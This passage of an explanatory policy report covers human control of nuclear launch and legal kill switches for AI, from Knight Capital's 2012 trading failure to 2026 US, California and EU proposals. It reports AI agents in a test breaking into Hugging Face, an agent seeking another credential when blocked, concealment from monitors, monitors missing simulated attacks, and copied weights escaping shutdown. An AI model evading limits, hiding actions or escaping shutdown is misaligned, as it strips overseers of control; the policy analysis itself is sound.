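The existing statute, Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The statute is weaker than an earlier House provision, which would have banned federal funding for launching nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control, according to FCNL's *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

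In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not set up a way to check whether either country complied. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeated the general principle that people must take ultimate responsibility for weapons.

| Text | What it reserves for people | Treatment of AI that warns or advises |
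|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Actions that carry out the president's nuclear decisions | Sees opportunities in early warning and planning, but calls for care |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Doesn't mention it |
| US report on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, May 2026 | A part in "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Requires a person to take part, but doesn't exclude AI |
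| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Doesn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets |

The committee draft would be the clearest prohibition of the four, but it takes effect only if Congress keeps the clause in the final act.

The June memorandum may have weakened another rule. It rescinded a 2024 national security memorandum and the accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human role in informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. The change leaves one fewer explicit, public prohibition, but it doesn't show that the government wants AI to launch weapons, since Section 1638 still applies and the US had restated its policy a month earlier.

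### Speed, human error and launch decisions

The argument for automating a launch starts with how little time people would have to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Officers need part of that time to confirm the attack and reach the president. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that this time was becoming too short, and proposed an AI system that could detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen in advance.

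Automation might also strengthen deterrence. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over whether to carry it out. But this reduced control also makes such a system dangerous after a false alarm.

False alarms could easily outnumber attacks. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every 200 years and a real attack occurs once every 1,000 years. Even if the system detects every attack, five of every six alarms will be false. Real warning systems have produced false alarms far more often, including serious ones in 1979, 1980 and 1983. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would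 involve many more missiles.

Waiting is the right choice whenever an alarm is false. If the attack is real, a country that waits may lose some of its weapons and perhaps its leaders, but its submarines at sea can still retaliate, and it can give other people authority to act if its leaders are lost. The argument for automating launch to save time is therefore strongest for a country that could lose its whole arsenal in a first strike, but even for that country, moving or hiding some weapons would be safer.

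A better argument for AI is that people make terrible mistakes. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one from Afghanistan in 2009, when Ray Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that pointed out contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision, because he believes AI can calculate probabilities but can't judge intentions in the confusion of close combat.

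This reasoning doesn't easily apply to nuclear warning. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as high altitude or open ocean, and a missile warning centre may resemble those more than a street battle. If AI became better than people at recognising false alarms, a general claim about human judgement would be a weak reason to ignore the AI.

A stronger reason to keep AI from launching is that, even if it detects false alarms better than people do, a military can use that ability without giving it the power to launch. Suppose an officer recognises 80% of false alarms and an AI system recognises 95%. With five false alarms in 1,000 years, the officer alone would allow one mistaken launch on average, and the AI alone would allow 0.25. If a launch requires both to accept the alarm, and their errors are independent, the average falls to 5 × 0.2 × 0.05 =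 0.05. However, either of them might wrongly reject a real alarm and delay retaliation.

Nobody can measure the AI's 95% with any confidence, because there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks to test it on and few serious false alarms, and an enemy could design a deception specifically for it. The officer's 80% is just as uncertain, but with a person in the decision, a mistaken launch requires a second failure. Since nobody can reverse a nuclear strike, this is a good reason to exclude AI from launch decisions altogether, as Stix and colleagues also recommend.

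### When AI supplies the warning

A ban on delegating the launch decision doesn't generally cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning while people keep the final decision.

That is reasonable if AI adds evidence that people can check, but dangerous if it replaces the evidence. Suppose a president has six minutes to decide and receives an AI summary giving 98% certainty of an attack and a recommended response. If the officers giving the briefing have seen only the same summary, nobody in the room has an independent reason to doubt it, and automation bias makes doubt less likely. Because the president makes the decision, this would count as human control under every text in the table except perhaps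 the May 2026 report, even though an AI error could still cause a launch.

The word "informing" in the US report gives some protection because it puts a person between the AI and the president. But if that person only forwards the AI's summary, they provide no more protection than the Patriot crew's approval did.

A useful rule would have to cover the evidence as well as the decision. It could require a warning from at least two kinds of sensor, with one route to the president that uses no AI. Officers who see the original data could record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The AI could be allowed to report signs of a false alarm but not to recommend a strike. These measures take time, so a military would need to test whether its officers could complete them within the few minutes available.

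Some proposals in Congress would partly limit AI's role in nuclear decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill would ban AI from nuclear targeting. It would also class any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", which is broad enough to include systems that carry a warning to the president (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The nuclear powers haven't agreed on limits for such tools, and the major ones have no active talks on how to put human control into practice.

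## Kill switches in law: from stock trading to AI

Financial regulators have required emergency controls on automated trading for more than a decade. US lawmakers now want similar controls for AI, and several proposals would let the government order a company to switch off its model. Such a requirement may achieve little by itself. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost $460 million even though the law already required it to have controls.

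### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router failed on 1 August, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, investigated. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

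The fault was years old. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

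At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the eighth server ran the old code. Without the counter, it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Senior staff saw large numbers of shares building up in one of Knight's accounts but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring tool raised no alerts, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind as trading volume rose.

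Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and now had to buy. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

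A simple automatic limit would have prevented nearly all of this. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held them, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Assuming the positions grew steadily, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router within a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it after about 41 seconds, with a loss of around $7 million. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

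### What trading rules require

The US market access rule had applied to Knight since July 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

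Knight had concluded that it complied with the rule. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders.

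The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of what Knight lost in the incident, so the fine probably added little to the firm's existing reasons to be careful.

Since January 2018, EU firms that use trading algorithms have needed a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the unexecuted orders they have sent, on every exchange. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Knight's staff lacked this information while trying to find the source of the trades. Exchanges need a kill function too, partly to cancel orders for firms that can't do so themselves because of a technical fault.

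US exchanges suspend trading in all shares when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. A 7% or 13% fall pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes after 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold triggered a halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Control | Who triggers it | Limit | Effect on open orders |
|---|---|---|---|
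| US market access rule | The broker's own automatic checks | Credit, capital, price and size limits that the broker sets | Blocks new orders, but doesn't itself cancel orders already at an exchange |
| EU kill function | The trading firm, or the exchange in some cases | No fixed figure | Cancels unexecuted orders |
| US market-wide halt | The exchanges, automatically | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | Stops orders from trading, but doesn't itself cancel them |

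A market-wide halt wouldn't have helped Knight, because the index fell by less than 1% that day. But Knight's trades moved individual share prices sharply. The share prices of 37 companies changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

The market access rule would have limited the loss most, because it works even if nobody notices a problem. A European kill function would have helped once somebody decided to use it, which at Knight might have taken most of the 45 minutes. None of the three controls reverses a completed trade, so a firm that stops its orders still owns whatever it has bought.

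### Agents that trade and pay

Knight's router followed fixed rules written by programmers. AI agents can now choose trades and payments themselves. The US broker Alpaca, for example, offers a connection that lets a language model place trades in a customer's account. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let agents pay with a customer's card.

Under the market access rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange has to apply the same limits whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent chose the trade. This is sensible because a broker can limit losses without understanding why an agent acted.

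When a limit blocks an order, however, a router will stop or resend it, while an agent still trying to finish its task may look for another account, as the agent at PocketOS looked for another credential. If each of five accounts has a $10,000 limit, an agent with access to all five can spend $50,000. The limit therefore has to cover everything the agent can use, just as the market access rule requires a limit for the firm as a whole.

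Payment systems can also provide a narrow kill switch. Mastercard's system replaces the card number with a token issued for an agent to use. Cancelling the token stops the agent's payments but leaves the customer's card working.

### From a single credential to a data centre

An AI model that runs as a commercial service depends on several layers of technology, and people can stop it at any of these layers, which Feldgoise and colleagues call intervention levels. Each level has an intervention owner, meaning whoever has the technical ability to stop the model there. The owner may be neither the company that developed the model nor the one that uses it.

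Each level also offers narrow and broad stops. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The table adds two levels above these and lists the usual owners.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Cancel one agent's access token | Cancel every token in a company's account | The company using the agent, or the service that issued the token |
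| Model service | Suspend one customer | Stop the model for everyone | The model's developer, or a cloud company that hosts it |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | The network operator or cloud company |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | The data centre's operator |

Companies already sell switches for the first level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. With it, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product controls, but the product presumably can't block a password the agent found elsewhere.

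Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing a stop by asking where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, suspending their account may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broad stops by different owners. In July, for instance, OpenAI could halt its own test runs, but the agents were also using a stranger's application at Modal and accounts on other services.

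The least disruptive stop is a poor choice if it takes too long to find. Suppose an agent is causing $1,000 of damage a minute. A narrow stop takes five minutes to identify and has an 80% chance of working, while an immediate shutdown of the whole service would cost customers $50,000. The comparison is:

cost of trying the narrow stop first = 5 × $1,000 = $5,000

expected saving = 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000

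The operator should try the narrow stop unless the damage is mounting too fast. At $170,000 a second, the rate at Knight, a five-minute delay costs $51 million, so the operator should shut everything down at once. Operators need to decide in advance when they would do this, because they won't have time during an incident. They also need the owners' emergency contacts and an agreement on who may act without asking anyone else.

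### Copied models and unnoticed escapes

A developer's switch works on computers and accounts that the developer controls. A trained model is a set of files of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer's servers or credentials. If an agent or a thief copies the weights to another company's computers, the copy will keep running even if the developer shuts down its whole service.

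Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. The best of these open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are catching up with leading US models. Representative Ted Lieu's office says his proposed kill switch bill wouldn't affect open-weight models, since released weights are hard to recall. This leaves a large gap, but a law that claimed to cover these models would be worse if nobody could carry out its orders.

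Switches in the hardware could stop some of these copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. If someone withdrew the authorisation, every model on those chips would stop, no matter who had the weights. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need to be much harder to circumvent. The countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones. Even then, it wouldn't affect chips that companies had already bought without it.

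An escape that nobody notices defeats every kind of switch that relies on a person to use it. The time an agent remains free has three parts:

time free = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest of its four break-ins. A switch that worked in one second instead of one hour would have made almost no difference. At OpenAI, the problem was that staff noticed early signs but took weeks to act on them.

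Monitoring is meant to shorten the first part, but it still misses a lot. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, so no alert from the monitors would have prompted anyone to use a kill switch. The monitors caught only eight of the 40 every time. These attacks were designed to be difficult, and the monitors may catch a larger share of ordinary misbehaviour. Researchers from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

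### The 2026 proposals and Europe's AI Act

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down. On 18 September 2026, he issued an executive order on AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asks experts to consider a shutoff but doesn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and said they would also consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies. The order also told state agencies to speed up work on two new laws about independent checks of AI systems.

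The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies should develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when companies refuse to act, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), an article in the Lost Coast Outpost. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. None of this is law yet, as the state legislature doesn't return until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

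The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In its draft of 13 July, it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, suspend particular users or end all access. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, could order any of these steps after any of four kinds of incident:

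- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment of an AI system's abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the draft defines as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend

The damage trigger comes too late for fast incidents. At Knight's rate of loss, an agent would cause $100 million in damage in about ten minutes. Before giving an order, the Secretary has to consult two other senior officials and determine that an incident has already occurred. The other three triggers allow earlier action, but they are very broad. For example, an agent that hides a failed test from its user might count as concealing an action. The draft therefore requires the response to be proportionate to the incident.

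The draft may also exclude the incident that its supporters cite. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for the bill. But all four triggers apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The government could argue that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer part of a test, but OpenAI could disagree, and the agents might still be running during the dispute. Researchers need the exclusion because they have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but it should end as soon as an agent affects a system outside the test.

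A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If it earned $50 billion a year from its models, or about $137 million a day, paying the penalty could cost less than obeying. The government could also go to court, which might be a stronger threat.

Feldgoise and colleagues link to two other proposals in Congress to require kill switches, a bill from Representative Tom Kean Jr and Senate bill 5417. In September Senator John Kennedy was preparing to introduce a kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the AI bills before Congress had no timetable for a vote. On 19 November three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the federal government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable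 Triggers* points out that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would justify an order.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, with a way to stop them. The person overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. That person decides when to use it, and Article 14 gives no official the power to order a stop. Article 93, however, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

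Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

| Measure | Trigger | Who may order a stop | Testing duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's September order | None | Nobody | None | In force, but on shutdowns it only asks for advice |
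| California's November recommendations | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State officials | Developers demonstrate that they can shut down their models | Not yet a bill |
| Lieu's bill, July draft | One of four kinds of incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | No drills, but an audit after each order | Introduced in the House |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer's judgement | The person overseeing the system | General testing before sale, with no specific stop drill | Law, but postponed |

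Article 14 is the only one of the four to require that a system stop in a safe state, which matters most for systems such as power grids. Lieu's draft comes close, as it would have the Secretary consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or returning customers to an earlier version.

California's recommendations include the best testing requirement. They would also cut companies' deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, while Lieu's draft allows 15 days. Two days is still far too long for the government to stop an incident in progress, but a report within that time could help prevent a second one.

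### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

The US government has already used export controls, rather than any of these laws, to make a company withdraw AI models. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order expanded voluntary oversight but did not require formal licensing or approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The withdrawal showed that an older law, which Congress hadn't written for AI emergencies, could still take away a developer's right to sell a model.

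Customers immediately had to switch to another model or wait. The difficulty of switching would have depended on what they used the model for. A company using it to draft marketing emails could probably change models in an afternoon, but a hospital that had tested an agent's medication orders on one model would need to repeat those tests on its replacement, which might take more than 19 days.

The order worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and was willing to comply. It would have had little effect on a model whose weights had already been published. The episode is also weak evidence that such an order could stop an agent in the middle of an attack, because taking a product off sale doesn't necessarily stop the developer from using it internally. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face.

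Lieu's draft would give a company in Anthropic's position a faster route to challenge an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on what prompted the order, and the company would have to tell its users how it might affect them.

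### Disruption, abuse and false confidence

Shutting down a popular model could do more damage than the incident that prompted it. If 10,000 businesses each lost $20,000 a day without the model, the shutdown would cost $200 million a day, twice the damage that would trigger an order under Lieu's draft. TechRepublic raised the same concern about businesses that rely on these models.

This is a good reason to start with narrow stops when there is time, and to make customers prepare. Bureau of AI advises companies to record how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working. A backup model helps only if the order doesn't cover it too. In July OpenAI had to stop a whole family of models, so a customer whose main and backup models both came from that family would have lost both.

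A government could also use a shutdown power for political reasons, such as punishing a company that criticised it or closing a service its opponents rely on. Vague triggers make this easier because an official can call almost any misbehaviour an emergency. Requiring a court's permission first would prevent some abuse but could make the power too slow to be useful. It would be better for an order to take effect immediately and expire after a few days unless a court extends it. Under Lieu's draft, the shutdown instead continues until the company successfully challenges the order.

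Governments may also want to stop a company from using its own switch, as the June memorandum on military AI shows. A law requiring every developer to have a working kill switch would have to specify who controls the switch when the customer is a military.

Anyone who gained control of a broad switch could cut off every customer at once, so it would attract criminals and hostile states, as well as agents trying to stop a rival or disable their own controls. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve a broad stop and keeping the switch's credentials off any system that agents can reach. Getting a second approval takes time, which matters when losses are growing by $170,000 a second. It therefore makes sense to let one person, or an automatic limit, carry out a narrow stop that is easy to reverse, and to require a second person only for stops that affect everyone.

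Knight mainly illustrates the danger of false confidence. It had a rule, a list of controls, regular reviews and a certificate from its chief executive, but none of them revealed that the router had no brake. An AI company could similarly comply with Lieu's draft by documenting a shutdown procedure that nobody had tried. California's proposed demonstration would be better evidence if the person judging it is independent. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Newsom's advisers suggest the state could choose each company's auditor.

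Even an honest shutdown demonstration could be too easy. Stopping one cooperative model under calm conditions is much simpler than stopping thousands of agents that have saved credentials on other companies' services. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them, and shutdown experiments on current models can't settle that question. In a realistic drill, inspectors would give staff no warning and not tell them which model was responsible. They would time how long staff took to find every running copy, cancel its credentials and remove any jobs it had scheduled elsewhere. They would then check the outside services directly, because the company's own records would not show anything its staff had missed.
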